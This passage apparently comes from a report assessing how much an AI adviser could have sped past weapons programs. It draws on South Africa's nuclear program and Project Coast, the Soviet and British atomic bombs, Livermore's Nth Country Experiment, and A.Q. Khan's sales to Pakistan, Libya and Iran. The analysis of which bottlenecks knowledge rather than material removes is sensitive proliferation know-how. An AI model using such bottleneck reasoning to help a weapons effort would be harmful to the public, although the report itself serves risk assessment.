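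| 1978 | A second, smaller device is ready | The plant yields its first small quantity in January |
| 1979 | The second device receives its uranium in November | The plant breaks down in August |
| 1981 | Armscor, the state arms manufacturer, opens a weapons facility | Production resumes in July |
| 1982 | Armscor completes its first device in December | Production continues |
| 1985 | The government limits the program to seven devices | Production continues |
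| 1990 | Dismantling begins in July | The plant closes in February |

F.W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon decided to give up the weapons. Technicians had largely finished taking them apart by the end of June 1991, and South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on July 10. De Klerk did not tell parliament about the weapons until March 1993.

Sources disagree about when this became a weapons program. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a chronology by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, cites an American intelligence report that put the start in 1973. De Klerk and IAEA officials said 1974. Stumpf writes that the official aim remained peaceful until about 1977, and that the government adopted a strategy of deterrence in April 1978. South Africa armed a device 19 months after adopting that strategy. This interval is very short because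 the country already had a working enrichment plant and a first device that lacked only its uranium.

The date physical work began matters more than the choice of label. The first device took between five and six years from the approval of development in 1974, or eight or nine years from the start of the plant's construction in 1971. The longer period is the fairer comparison with the five years that Brown and colleagues' hypothetical state needs, since that state also has to produce its own uranium.

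The 1979 device was basic and meant for an underground test. That was enough for the government's strategy, which was to keep quiet about the weapons and reveal or test one in an emergency. A state that wanted a weapon its air force could carry would have had to wait longer.

### The devices waited for the uranium

The designers finished well before the enrichment plant had enriched enough uranium for a device. Their first device was ready in 1977 and never received any uranium. Their second, built in 1978 to support the new strategy, went without it for between 10 and 19 months. An AI model that sped up only the design work would therefore not have given South Africa a nuclear weapon any sooner.

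The plant took about six years to build and start up. Another 32 months passed between March 1977, when all of it was running, and November 1979, when a device received its uranium. Part of this delay was unavoidable because a plant of this kind has to run for months before it yields fully enriched product. Most of the rest was spent accumulating and processing enough material at a low rate of output. A bigger plant would have been quicker, but building one would have required money more than knowledge.

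Missing knowledge probably accounts for some of the six years of construction. Nobody had used this process on an industrial scale, and the plant was originally meant to test whether it worked. An adviser might also have recommended a different process in 1969. South Africa later built a larger plant using the same technology to fuel its power station, and closed it in 1995 because its product cost too much. But a more efficient process would have helped only if South Africa could make or import the equipment, and Stumpf does not discuss what the alternatives would have required.

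Stumpf writes that Armscor completed its later devices at a rate of fewer than one a year, which also matched the plant's production of uranium.

### The breakdown of 1979

In August 1979 an unwanted chemical reaction destroyed much of the uranium gas that the plant was processing. The plant restarted in April 1980 but yielded no weapons material until July 1981. Production of weapons material therefore stopped for 23 months, although the plant was shut down for only eight of them.

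The plant had already produced material in 1978 and 1979, so the first armed device didn't depend on the lost production. The second came in December 1982, three years after the first, and the breakdown probably explains most of that gap. Armscor was setting up its new facility during the same period, so the move between organisations may have added little delay. South Africa built fewer than one device a year, so it would have built fewer than two more in the 23 months of lost production. It finished six of the seven it had planned.

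The breakdown was a problem of both knowledge and equipment. The plant's staff hadn't foreseen the reaction, though a good chemist who knew the plant might have. No foreign colleague had run a similar plant, so any adviser would have had to reason from general principles. After the reaction, the right explanation could have saved some of the eight months' shutdown but little of the 15 months that followed. When the plant was new, it had needed ten months of full operation before yielding its first product, and no explanation could have shortened that process much. Under the strict test, most of the delay is therefore material-limited, although a warning in July 1979 might have saved all of it.

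### Staff, money and the reliability of the record

Stumpf puts the program's cost at less than 680 million rand over ten years, which he converts to $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate. The rand had lost most of its value against the dollar by then, so the program cost considerably more in dollars at the time. Even at three times Stumpf's dollar figure, it would have been far cheaper than Iraq's program.

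He gives no staff figures. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* reports that 250 people ran the pilot plant around the clock. That figure excludes the designers, Armscor's staff and the people who built the plant, but the total must have been far smaller than Iraq's several thousand.

Stumpf had reasons to present the program as cheap and orderly, since he ran the corporation that made the uranium. Robert Kelley, an American nuclear weapons engineer who examined the program in person, is less flattering. He writes that engineers, physicists, policymakers and soldiers often worked at cross purposes. In his account, they produced credible devices too late to be of much use, and the delay helped persuade the government to give up the program. Stumpf attributes that decision to the fading military threat.

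The two accounts may describe different parts of the work. The number of devices could have kept pace with the uranium supply, as Stumpf says, while quarrels slowed efforts to turn them into weapons the armed forces could use.

Inspectors checked the history of uranium production more thoroughly than the rest, spending 21 months comparing the plant's operating records with its declared output. The IAEA found no evidence that the declared inventory was incomplete, although its early calculations for the two enrichment plants had shown apparent discrepancies. There is less evidence to check the organisational history against. According to South African History Online, the government destroyed an estimated 12,000 documents when it dismantled the weapons.

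### Help from abroad and from local industry

South Africa began with several advantages that Iraq had to buy or build. It mined its own uranium and had founded an Atomic Energy Board in 1948. The board moved into a research centre near Pretoria in 1961, and a research reactor followed in 1965. Brown and colleagues' hypothetical state has much the same advantages, so their estimate of five years already assumes them. A country without them would probably take longer, but we can't tell from the South African record how much longer.

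Foreign knowledge helped most at the start. In the 1960s, the United States was openly studying how to use nuclear explosives in construction, and South Africa's first investigation consisted of reading the published literature. Stumpf describes the enrichment process as home-grown.

Contacts with Israel came later. The two countries exchanged official visits in 1976, and the Nuclear Museum reports that they traded nuclear materials and missile technology. This trade is unlikely to have brought the first device forward by much. By then the device was about a year from completion and the plant was partly running, and the trade seems to have concerned missiles and more advanced weapons than South Africa ever built.

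The loss of American supplies had mixed effects on the weapons program. In 1976 the United States stopped sending fuel for the research reactor, so the pilot plant had to make that fuel too. In 1986 the plant spent about half a year making fuel for the power station. Both jobs took capacity away from weapons. But Stumpf thinks the American cut-offs pushed the government towards building a deterrent. If so, they may have sped up the program overall.

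### Project Coast

The defence minister approved Project Coast in 1981. Its official purposes were to protect South African troops in Angola against chemical attack and to find new ways of controlling crowds, after police shot schoolchildren in Soweto in 1976. Daniel Knobel, the general who managed it from 1988, denied that it ever sought offensive biological weapons. But *The South African Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (Gould and Folb, 2000) quotes internal documents that list offensive research and the industrial capacity to produce weapons among the project's objectives.

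The army hid the chemical and biological work in front companies. Gould and Folb count 120 employees from 1986 onwards at Delta G Scientific, the chemical company, and about 43 professional staff at Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, the biological one. Many of the scientists came from universities, attracted by high salaries and time for their own research.

Gould and Folb's later book, *Project Coast* (2002), finds that most of the chemical and biological agents were for crowd control and assassination. The chemical company produced 20 tons of a strong tear gas and about a ton each of two street drugs, whose purpose remains unknown. The biological company supplied poisons to police and military agents for murders, but Gould and Folb found no evidence that it produced biological agents in large quantities. It also sought a contraceptive that women could be given without their knowledge, but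 had nothing usable when the research contracts ended.

The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *Special Investigation into Project Coast* called the research "pedestrian, misdirected, ineffectual and unproductive". The commission, which investigated abuses under apartheid, had only about four months and needed an outside pharmacologist, Folb, to interpret the documents. Gould also took part, so their study and the commission's verdict are not independent. Later researchers are more cautious. The Trench's *Verification and Transparency* describes the full technical capabilities of the biological work as still unclear.

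#### One man in charge

Wouter Basson, a young military doctor, designed Project Coast and ran it from day to day. A committee of senior officers was supposed to supervise him, but Gould and Folb write that it met only about once a year, to discuss budgets. Knobel told the commission that the committee's members lacked the scientific background to follow the projects in detail. Officially, a technical group also planned the research, but scientists who testified at Basson's trial said they had never heard of it.

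Basson travelled abroad in 1981 and reported that other countries left offensive research to civilian fronts until the weapons stage. The army designed its program on this model, although, according to Gould and Folb, Basson was wrong about Western programs. An adviser could easily have corrected him. The army might have set up front companies anyway, since they hid its involvement and let it buy supplies that a military unit could not.

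Nobody above Basson was in a position to notice poor research, and secrecy kept the scientists from knowing what their colleagues were doing. An officer who visited Israel and West Germany in 1988 reported that the program was "fundamentally sound and up to date", and the commission later found that the military and the government held it in high respect. The committee might have learned that the research was poor if it had asked an AI model to review the experiments, but it would have needed to want the review and to have the results. Knobel said the committee preferred not to know many details of Basson's dealings.

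#### Where the money went

Financial control was also poor. The military's head of finance asked repeatedly in 1992 for the project's contracts and never received them. Auditors checked signatures and totals but did not inspect the laboratories to see whether the equipment existed. The commission put the cost at tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of rand and concluded that several people involved had enriched themselves substantially.

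The sale of the front companies attracted the most suspicion. In 1990 and 1991 the state cancelled its research contracts, compensated the companies, and sold them to their managers and staff at favourable prices. Gould and Folb report that shareholders in the biological company received R18 million, about half through a company and a trust connected with the biological company's managing director. Prosecutors charged Basson with fraud over the sales. A court acquitted him of all charges in 2002, and the judge noted that ministers had examined and approved the terms.

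Whatever the legal position, the biological research doesn't seem to have lacked money. The arrangement that made the spending impossible to check did more serious damage, because it also prevented anyone from comparing the spending with results.

### Technology or organisation?

South Africa's two programs suggest that organisation may matter more than technology. The same government ran both in secret, with overlapping dates and fairly small workforces, yet the nuclear program succeeded even though it needed a new industrial plant. Established institutions ran the nuclear work, which had a clear product, and they could measure progress by weighing the uranium. Project Coast had no such measure. Armscor might have managed it more professionally, but had declined to take part because the work was too sensitive. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts South Africa among the small programs that management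 problems held back, as they did larger ones.

But Project Coast was not mainly an attempt to build a weapon of mass destruction. It gave the security forces tear gas and poisons, which were much of what they wanted, so its lack of a military biological weapon was only partly a failure. Kelley's account also complicates the argument that poor organisation held the biological program back. If the nuclear program was badly coordinated too, bad coordination was not enough to stop it, perhaps because a simple nuclear design leaves less to get wrong once the uranium is available.

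Technology alone doesn't explain the results any better. In Iraq, a biological program with a few hundred people filled weapons in under six years, while a much larger nuclear program never finished. In South Africa, the nuclear program succeeded and the biological one did little.

Comparing South Africa's two programs can't show which of these causes mattered, because the programs differed in technology, aims, leadership and institutions. That would require evidence from a South African biological program managed by Armscor or a nuclear one managed by Basson.

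### The delays by class

Project Coast had no finishing date to bring forward, so its rows concern its chance of producing a military weapon.

| Program | Delay or obstacle | Length | Effect | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Building a plant for an untried process | About six years | Helped set the date of the first device | Material-limited, with a knowledge-limited part of unknown size |
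| Nuclear | Running the plant until one device had its uranium | 32 months | Helped set the date of the first device | Material-limited |
| Nuclear | Breakdown of the plant | 23 months | None on the first device; cost less than two later ones | Mostly material-limited, though a warning might have prevented it |
| Nuclear | Loss of the test site | From August 1977 | Probably none on the first device | Organisational |
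| Nuclear | Making reactor fuel in the weapons plant | About half a year in 1986, and some capacity at other times | Probably small | Material-limited |
| Project Coast | No clear aim to build a military biological weapon | Throughout | Probably large | Organisational |
| Project Coast | Weak supervision and secrecy between scientists | Throughout | Probably large | Organisational |
| Project Coast | Poor research | Throughout | Uncertain | Knowledge-limited and organisational |
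| Project Coast | Sale of the laboratories | 1990 to 1991 | Ended the research contracts | Organisational |

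## What happened when programs were handed the knowledge

Nobody gave the Manhattan Project or South Africa all the answers in advance, so any estimate of how much time perfect advice would have saved them is partly a guess. Three other efforts started with much of what the Manhattan Project had learned. The Soviet Union got it from spies, Britain got it from scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and a few young American physicists got what they could from published sources.

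The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that the knowledge a program is handed is worth less than it seems, because building a nuclear weapon depends on tacit knowledge. They say that if the experienced designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a sense be "uninvented" even though the textbooks survived, and anyone who wanted one would have to repeat something like the original invention. Their newspaper summary of the argument, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), relies partly on the Soviet and British programs. Both set out to copy the American plutonium bomb, and both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it.

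### What the Soviet spies supplied

In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London sent Moscow the MAUD report, the British finding that an atomic bomb was feasible. Nothing happened for almost a year, according to the historian David Holloway in *David Holloway's Interview* (Nuclear Museum, 2018). The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov soon took charge of it. Holloway estimates that it still had no more than about 1,000 people in early 1945.

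Hiroshima led Stalin to order on August 20, 1945, that the bomb be made the state's highest priority. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, four years after that order and nearly seven years after its first bomb project began.

*Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, describes what spies gave the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, supplied extensive written data on the weapons work and on gaseous diffusion, the enrichment method that Oak Ridge eventually settled on. David Greenglass, a machinist, added material on weapon components, and the British physicist Allan Nunn May reported on the project in general. The committee also listed Bruno Pontecorvo, a reactor physicist who fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, as a spy, though it had no proof that he had spied before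 then. It did not include Theodore Hall, a young Los Alamos physicist whose spying became public only in 1995.

In June 1945, before the Trinity test, Fuchs gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Kurchatov and Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, decided to copy it because they were under pressure to work quickly.

### Estimates of the time saved

Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. A few months later, the Joint Committee said that Fuchs, Greenglass, May and Pontecorvo had together sped it up by at least 18 months. Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) says that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, which implies a saving of roughly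 two to three years. The historian Michael Gordin suggests in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) that the Soviets may have saved no time, because they put so much work into checking what they received. He accepts that the information spared them a lot of uncertainty.

The committee reasoned that the Americans had built three enrichment plants because they couldn't tell which process was best, whereas the Soviets could avoid the false leads. But Holloway says the Soviets also pursued every path, because Stalin wanted the bomb as fast as possible. They could therefore have used their spies' information to avoid the cost of the extra paths, but they seem to have paid for them anyway.

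The committee also argued that the United States would have been 18 months further ahead if it had known early in the war what the Soviets knew by the end of 1945. This estimate is for the first country to build a bomb. By the time Stalin ordered his crash program, everyone knew that a bomb worked, and the US government had just published the Smyth Report, an official account of the main methods, so the uplift from spying is only what the spies added to this public knowledge.

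How much time a piece of intelligence saves depends on when the program would have learned the same thing itself. Spies told the Soviet program about the discovery that had forced Los Alamos to change its plutonium design in 1944. Soviet physicists could not have made that discovery then, because they had no plutonium to measure. If they had gone ahead with the wrong design and learned of the problem in 1947, from their first small samples, they could have done much of the redesign while they waited for the production reactor, which started only in June 1948. In that case the intelligence might have saved very little time. If they had learned of the problem after the reactor started, the whole redesign might have delayed the bomb, perhaps by a year or more.

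### Uranium and plant

In August 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where they would get their uranium. Groves had quietly bought up 97 percent of the world's known supply, according to Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and the Soviet Union had hardly prospected for its own. That year a Soviet mission to defeated Germany found about 100 tons of hidden uranium oxide. Holloway, citing Khariton, reports that Kurchatov thought this find saved a year on the first experimental reactor. A year is also Dean's lower estimate of the time saved by everything Fuchs supplied, though a year saved on the reactor may not have meant a year saved on the bomb.

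By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked in some way on the Soviet project. About half of them were mining or prospecting for uranium, many in East Germany, and another 200,000 or so were in construction. Only about 100,000 worked in the laboratories and production plants. These figures date from two years after the test, but they give some idea of how little of the labour went into problems that a spy could help with.

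The Soviet plants ran late. Kurchatov already had the American design when he first promised a bomb for 1947, and he missed that date by about two years. Holloway says problems closed the production reactor for a year, but the bomb was tested only 14 months after the reactor started, so the closure was probably shorter. Enrichment took even longer. The Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, even though Fuchs had described the process in detail. Holloway thinks the first Soviet bomb would have used uranium if the plant had been ready in time. Making the diffusion barrier, which had also troubled Oak Ridge, depended more on skill than on facts, and Fuchs, as a theorist, was poorly placed to pass on that skill.

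Gordin attributes most of the Soviet delay to the uranium shortage, run-down heavy industry and the competing needs of civilians. Stalin could force resources into the project despite all three, which is why the Soviets built a bomb sooner than most American forecasts predicted.

### Why the Soviets had to check everything

Kurchatov wrote that espionage had provided "very important guidelines for our research" (quoted in the Carnegie Corporation's 1995 summary of Holloway's work). Most of his staff never saw the guidelines. Because he could not reveal where they came from, many scientists believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable intuition.

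Even the few who knew the source could not fully trust it. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books in 1995, writes that Khariton's team had to check everything because they couldn't be sure Fuchs's description was reliable. Beria had long feared that the intelligence was planted, and the scientists expected severe punishment if the test failed.

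All this checking took a great deal of effort, but much of it could take place while the reactor was still under construction, so Gordin may be right about the effort but too pessimistic about the schedule. The staff also learned the work by repeating it. *The Khariton version* (1993), by Khariton and Smirnov, rejects the claim that Soviet intelligence, rather than Soviet physicists, produced the first bomb, though Khariton had a personal stake in the matter. Holloway, who is more neutral, reaches the compatible view that the intelligence was very important but only a country with strong physicists could have used it.

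Some of the intelligence was wrong. In 1948 Fuchs passed on American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet government set up two groups to study the subject but gave the intelligence to only one. The second group included the young physicist Andrei Sakharov, who proposed a different design that the Soviet Union successfully tested in 1953. According to Peierls, the American ideas were misleading, and the second group had found that the first group's design would not work. Fuchs had accurately reported what the Americans then believed. Nobody has estimated how much time the Soviet program lost to the false lead, but the government limited the damage by keeping the intelligence from one competent group.

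Stolen documents and an AI adviser both supply explicit knowledge to people who have to decide whether to believe it. An AI model could answer a follow-up question at once, whereas Kurchatov could at best send one through the intelligence service and wait for a courier. But after July 1945 he knew that the bomb described in his documents had worked. A model's answer to a new question would not have been tested in this way, so a cautious program might check it as thoroughly as the Soviets checked the stolen documents.

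### Britain: people as well as papers

Unlike the Soviet Union, Britain had several scientists who had worked on the American plutonium bomb. One of them, Fuchs, returned in 1946 and became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's main atomic laboratory. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) points out that both programs drew on Fuchs, but the Soviet Union worked from his documents rather than with him in person. Britain still didn't test its first bomb until October 3, 1952, three years after the Soviet Union and more than seven years after Trinity.

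Policy accounts for part of that time. The government approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, but ministers didn't decide to build a bomb until January 1947, 17 months after the war ended. This probably delayed the test by much less than 17 months, because the slowest part of the work had already begun. Meanwhile, the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off from its American sources, so British scientists couldn't consult the Americans who had done the work the British hadn't seen.

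Building the plutonium plant took longest. The first reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, started in October 1950, nearly five years after the government approved the idea, and Britain obtained its first plutonium from the site early in 1952. The Soviet Union started its production reactor less than three years after Stalin's order. British ministers also wanted a bomb, but they were rebuilding the country for voters who expected new housing, and they could not spend as much as Stalin.

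The effect of missing know-how is harder to isolate. Mackenzie and Spinardi write that the British met "a multitude of practical problems" and ended up with a significantly different bomb. Dennis attributes one of the changes to British fear of an accident if they completed the bomb's assembly in flight, as the Americans had done with their wartime weapon. But the test came only about half a year after the first plutonium, and the British spent some of that time getting everything to Australia, so problems with the weapon itself can have delayed the test by a few months at most. Missing know-how may also account for some of the years spent on the plant, since British scientists had worked at Los Alamos but had little access to Hanford.

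Britain's program is a better test than the Soviet Union's of the effect of advice from an experienced colleague. Its Los Alamos veterans could answer new questions, and they could also show people what to do, which an AI model that only writes cannot. But each veteran knew only part of the work, while a model might know something about all of it.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In spring 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without secret information, to learn what an "Nth country", the next state to seek the bomb, could manage. The Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) says the participants had little or no experience even in nuclear physics.

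According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The laboratory expected the experiment to last one year, but it lasted almost three. The physicists worked part-time and put in about three person-years in total. They had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final one a year later.

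In April 1967 they submitted the design to a "hypothetical test", in which no one built anything. They learned the result only after their final briefing at the laboratory, when James Frank, a veteran weapons designer there, told them the design would have worked and produced an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima. They could have finished much sooner with a simpler weapon but had found the harder one more interesting. Two reviewers remarked that a government might care more about quick results.

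The physicists noted that, unlike the scientists at wartime Los Alamos, they knew a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published research. Los Alamos had needed far more people, partly because its staff also had to make measurements, build weapons and test one. Even allowing for that extra work, published knowledge had greatly reduced the effort needed for design.

The experiment left out most of a weapons program. Its report estimated that a plant to produce the plutonium would cost $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. Nobody had to make a component or work out why one was faulty. The physicists had the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical support. Frank did not think that just any three physicists could have done it, and these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. The Department of Energy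 still keeps most of the report secret, so outsiders can't check the verdict.

To avoid giving the team an adviser, Livermore let the physicists communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody would give away an answer by their expression. The experiment is therefore evidence about the baseline, meaning what physicists can do without an adviser. If a state's own physicists could design a first weapon from open sources in the 1960s, an AI model adds less by helping them do it now. It might greatly shorten the three years of part-time work, but the designers would probably then have to wait for their plutonium.

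### Skill or production capacity?

The later programs had information that the first one lacked, but they were not much faster. MacKenzie and Spinardi's explanation is that they had to create the skills afresh. Interviews with American weapons designers support the idea that such skills exist. The designers insisted that computer simulations had not replaced human judgement, and Dennis writes that the American laboratories take about ten years to turn an excellent physicist into a good designer. He also notes that Livermore's first two weapon tests failed, although its staff had access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Those failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because Livermore was deliberately trying new designs and materials.

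The rival explanation is that production capacity determined when the Soviet Union got the bomb. In September 1945 Groves estimated that the Soviets would need three years to develop the science and five to solve the industrial problems. His total was too high, but Gordin thinks he was right that the industrial problems would slow them down.

Comparing the Soviet program's speed with the Manhattan Project's doesn't show which of these answers is right. The Soviet Union was poorer than the United States and had just lost some 26 million people, so without help it might have taken far longer than four years. The stolen information could therefore have saved it a lot of time even though it took about as long as the Americans. The relevant comparison is with how long the Soviet Union would have needed without that information, which only Holloway's estimate addresses directly.

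The order of events is more informative. Hanford's first reactor started less than ten months before Trinity, and the Soviet production reactor started 14 months before the Soviet test. Hanford soon had more reactors, and the Soviet one had to shut down for repairs, so little of the difference could have come from a delay in turning plutonium into a bomb. Britain also tested its bomb soon after producing its first plutonium. If a lack of design skill had been the main obstacle, finished plutonium should have sat in storage while the designers struggled, but it did not sit there for long.

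This counts against a strong version of MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, in which the skill of weapon designers sets the pace. They accept that builders who took short cuts might make a crude device fairly quickly, and they cite South Africa. A weaker version survives, because running a reactor or an enrichment plant also takes skill. Even with Fuchs's data, the Soviet Union did not have a working enrichment plant in time for its first bomb. All the cases here fit Dennis's conclusion that a program without tacit knowledge is likely to fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop.

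The two answers therefore overlap in the plant, where the record rarely shows whether the staff lacked equipment or experience. An adviser who could help with faults there would have been more likely to bring the first Soviet or British test forward than one who supplied a better bomb design.

| Program | Delay | Length | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet | MAUD report left unused | About 11 months | Organisational |
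| Soviet | Small wartime project | September 1942 to August 1945 | Organisational and material-limited |
| Soviet | Finding and mining uranium | Worst in 1945 and 1946 | Material-limited |
| Soviet | Building the production reactor and getting it to run properly | Until 1949 | Material-limited and knowledge-limited (tacit) |
| Soviet | Enriching uranium | Until 1951; off the critical path to the first bomb | Material-limited and knowledge-limited (tacit) |
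| British | No decision to build a bomb | 17 months; smaller effect on the test date | Organisational |
| British | Building the plant and producing plutonium | December 1945 to early 1952 | Mainly material-limited, with a knowledge-limited part of unknown size |
| British | Practical problems with the weapon | A few months at most on the test date | Knowledge-limited, partly tacit |

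## The A.Q. Khan network: the same help given to different states

A.Q. Khan supplied several governments, whereas Klaus Fuchs's documents went to only one, so nobody can know what a weaker government would have done with them. After he had helped Pakistan enrich uranium, Khan and his associates sold drawings, advice and centrifuges (machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas) to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The trade lasted almost two decades before Khan was arrested and publicly confessed in 2004, according to IPI's summary of *Nuclear Black Markets*, a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS).

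Related machines and drawings therefore reached states with very different engineers, budgets and aims. The help also differed, since Khan came to Pakistan in person while his customers got deliveries of uneven quality.

### Pakistan before and after Khan

Pakistan was already seeking a bomb when Khan offered his services. Munir Ahmed Khan (no relation), who had been arguing for a deterrent since 1967, became head of the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission in 1972 and planned to make plutonium. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. Pakistan began designing a weapon shortly afterwards, according to a declassified State Department memo reported by the Los Angeles Times (1992). Pakistan also added uranium enrichment to its plans.

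A.Q. Khan wrote to Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, in September 1974, while working in the Netherlands for Urenco, the European enrichment company whose technology later reached Iraq. The Nuclear Museum dates his return to Pakistan to that December, while MERIP's *Pakistan's Nuclear Fix* (1986) gives 1975. A visit followed by a permanent move would explain the difference. He took over the centrifuge project in July 1976.

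Most of the later dates come from a television interview with Khan, which Aftergood (2009) summarises in *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program*. The project first enriched uranium on April 6, 1978, and produced weapon-grade uranium by early 1983. On December 10, 1984, Khan told General Zia, Pakistan's ruler, that a weapon could be tested at a week's notice. Khan liked to boast about his speed, and elsewhere he gave 1982 as the date for weapon-grade uranium. But the dates are plausible given an American estimate from early summer 1981. State Department analysts thought then that Pakistan could probably already build a workable device but was unlikely to have enough fissile material for a test until 1983, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. As in South Africa, the designers seem to have been waiting for uranium.

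Pakistan did not test a weapon until May 1998. If Khan was telling the truth, politics explains the gap of more than 13 years between 1984 and that test, so 1984 is the better finishing date. Counting to 1984, Pakistan took about ten and a half years from India's test, roughly as long as Iraq would have taken if it had finished in late 1992.

### What the copied designs saved

The political historian Mansoor Ahmed thinks Khan contributed much less than his reputation suggests. According to a review of Ahmed's book *Pakistan's Pathway to the Bomb* (2022), he argues that the Atomic Energy Commission had picked centrifuges as the most promising method before Khan's letter arrived, and that Bhutto approved its centrifuge laboratory in February 1975. Ahmed accepts that some of Khan's information was useful, because it gave the staff confidence and showed them what they would need. His new evidence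 includes the private papers of Munir Khan, A.Q. Khan's rival, so he may understate A.Q. Khan's role. Still, his account agrees with the finding in *Nuclear Weapons Latency* that Khan's effect on the timetable may have been minimal.

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, goes further and argues that the stolen plans slowed Pakistan down. Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan copied it. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they did not explain the designers' choices. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler machine to use them and had to revise the rest of its enrichment plans. Montgomery cites an estimate by R. Scott Kemp that Pakistan needed six years to complete its centrifuge, while countries that developed simpler ones on their own needed two on average.

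That comparison makes the independent programs look more successful than they were, because the average leaves out countries that tried to develop a centrifuge and never managed it. Nobody knows whether Pakistan, on its own, would have been one of them. Kemp's figures do suggest that the choice of design mattered more than the amount of detail in the plans. An adviser who had told Pakistan in 1975 which machine suited its industry might have saved more time than Khan's drawings did.

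Even with good designs, Pakistan would have had a lot left to do. Nearly five years passed between the first enrichment and weapon-grade uranium, while Pakistan built its main plant at Kahuta and learned to run it. It had already saved some time by overlapping the work. *The road to Pakistan's uranium enrichment*, a participant's account in Arab News, describes how staff started the prototypes, the pilot plant and the blueprints for Kahuta at the same time and worked 16 to 18 hours a day. Dawn reported that Mark Fitzpatrick, who edited the IISS study, said in 2007 that the program still depended to some extent on foreign supplies.

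Munir Khan's rival commission offers a rough comparison. He devised a plutonium production reactor in 1972, the commission began work on it in 1986, and it was complete by 1998. The uranium program, which had A.Q. Khan's plans, produced weapon-grade material about 15 years sooner. The plans do not account for the whole gap, because the reactor was late partly for political reasons. The government's priorities changed over the years, and the reactor's sponsors repeatedly lost policy disputes. Some of Zia's advisers tried to confine the commission to power and agriculture.

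China's reported help complicates Pakistan's record further. In 1983 the State Department concluded that China had cooperated with Pakistan on producing fissile material and "possibly also nuclear weapon design", according to Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009). Smith and Warrick's *Pakistan's Khan confirms China's help with nukes* describes written accounts in which Khan says that China handed over enough weapons-grade uranium for two bombs in 1982. Physics Today's *Khan documents confirms Chinese help in nuclear weapon research* (2009) adds that he described receiving a bomb blueprint, and that China denied the transfer when American officials raised it privately. If Khan is right, Pakistan's ten and a half years are not a baseline for a country that has only stolen enrichment plans, because Pakistan also had help from a nuclear-armed state.

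### Libya: equipment without engineers

Libya tried to develop centrifuges before it bought any. From the early 1980s until 1992 a foreign expert worked with its technicians, and by Libya's account they never got a centrifuge to run. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008) describes what followed.

Khan offered to sell Libya enrichment technology in January 1984. Libya declined because the official who met him thought the technology required more science and industry than Libya had. Libya made a deal with him between 1989 and 1991, but it got mostly information and felt it had overpaid. It went back to the network in 1995, and in 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for another 200. It first tested one successfully in October 2000.

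Libya then ordered 10,000 machines of a newer model. Parts began arriving in large quantities in December 2002, but they never included everything needed for a complete machine. The network also supplied documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. Libya said it had done nothing with them, and the IAEA found no sign that it had. The agency concluded that Libya was not able to design or make weapon components. When Libya renounced the program on December 19, 2003, it had not enriched any uranium.

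### Iran: twenty years to a working plant

Iran bought drawings and some parts of two dismantled centrifuges in 1987. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2007), Iran says that it assigned only three researchers to the project for the next six years, and that they did not ask the network for help with their technical problems.

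Iran received more equipment between 1994 and 1996, most of which Libya had originally ordered, but it kept struggling to make parts and reliable machines until 1999. In 1996 it received drawings of a newer model as compensation for the poor quality of earlier deliveries, but it did not use them until 2002. Iranian officials told the IAEA that the country had lacked the skills to make such a machine before then.

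Iran tested the older model successfully at the end of the 1990s and decided to build a plant at Natanz. By November 2007, 20 years after the first purchase, Iran had installed nearly 3,000 centrifuges there and fed uranium into them, though more slowly than the plant's design allowed. Some of those 20 years passed without enrichment work because Iran suspended it for much of 2003 to 2006 during talks with European governments. Iran has always described the program as civilian, and in 2007 the IAEA could not yet judge the original purpose of parts of it.

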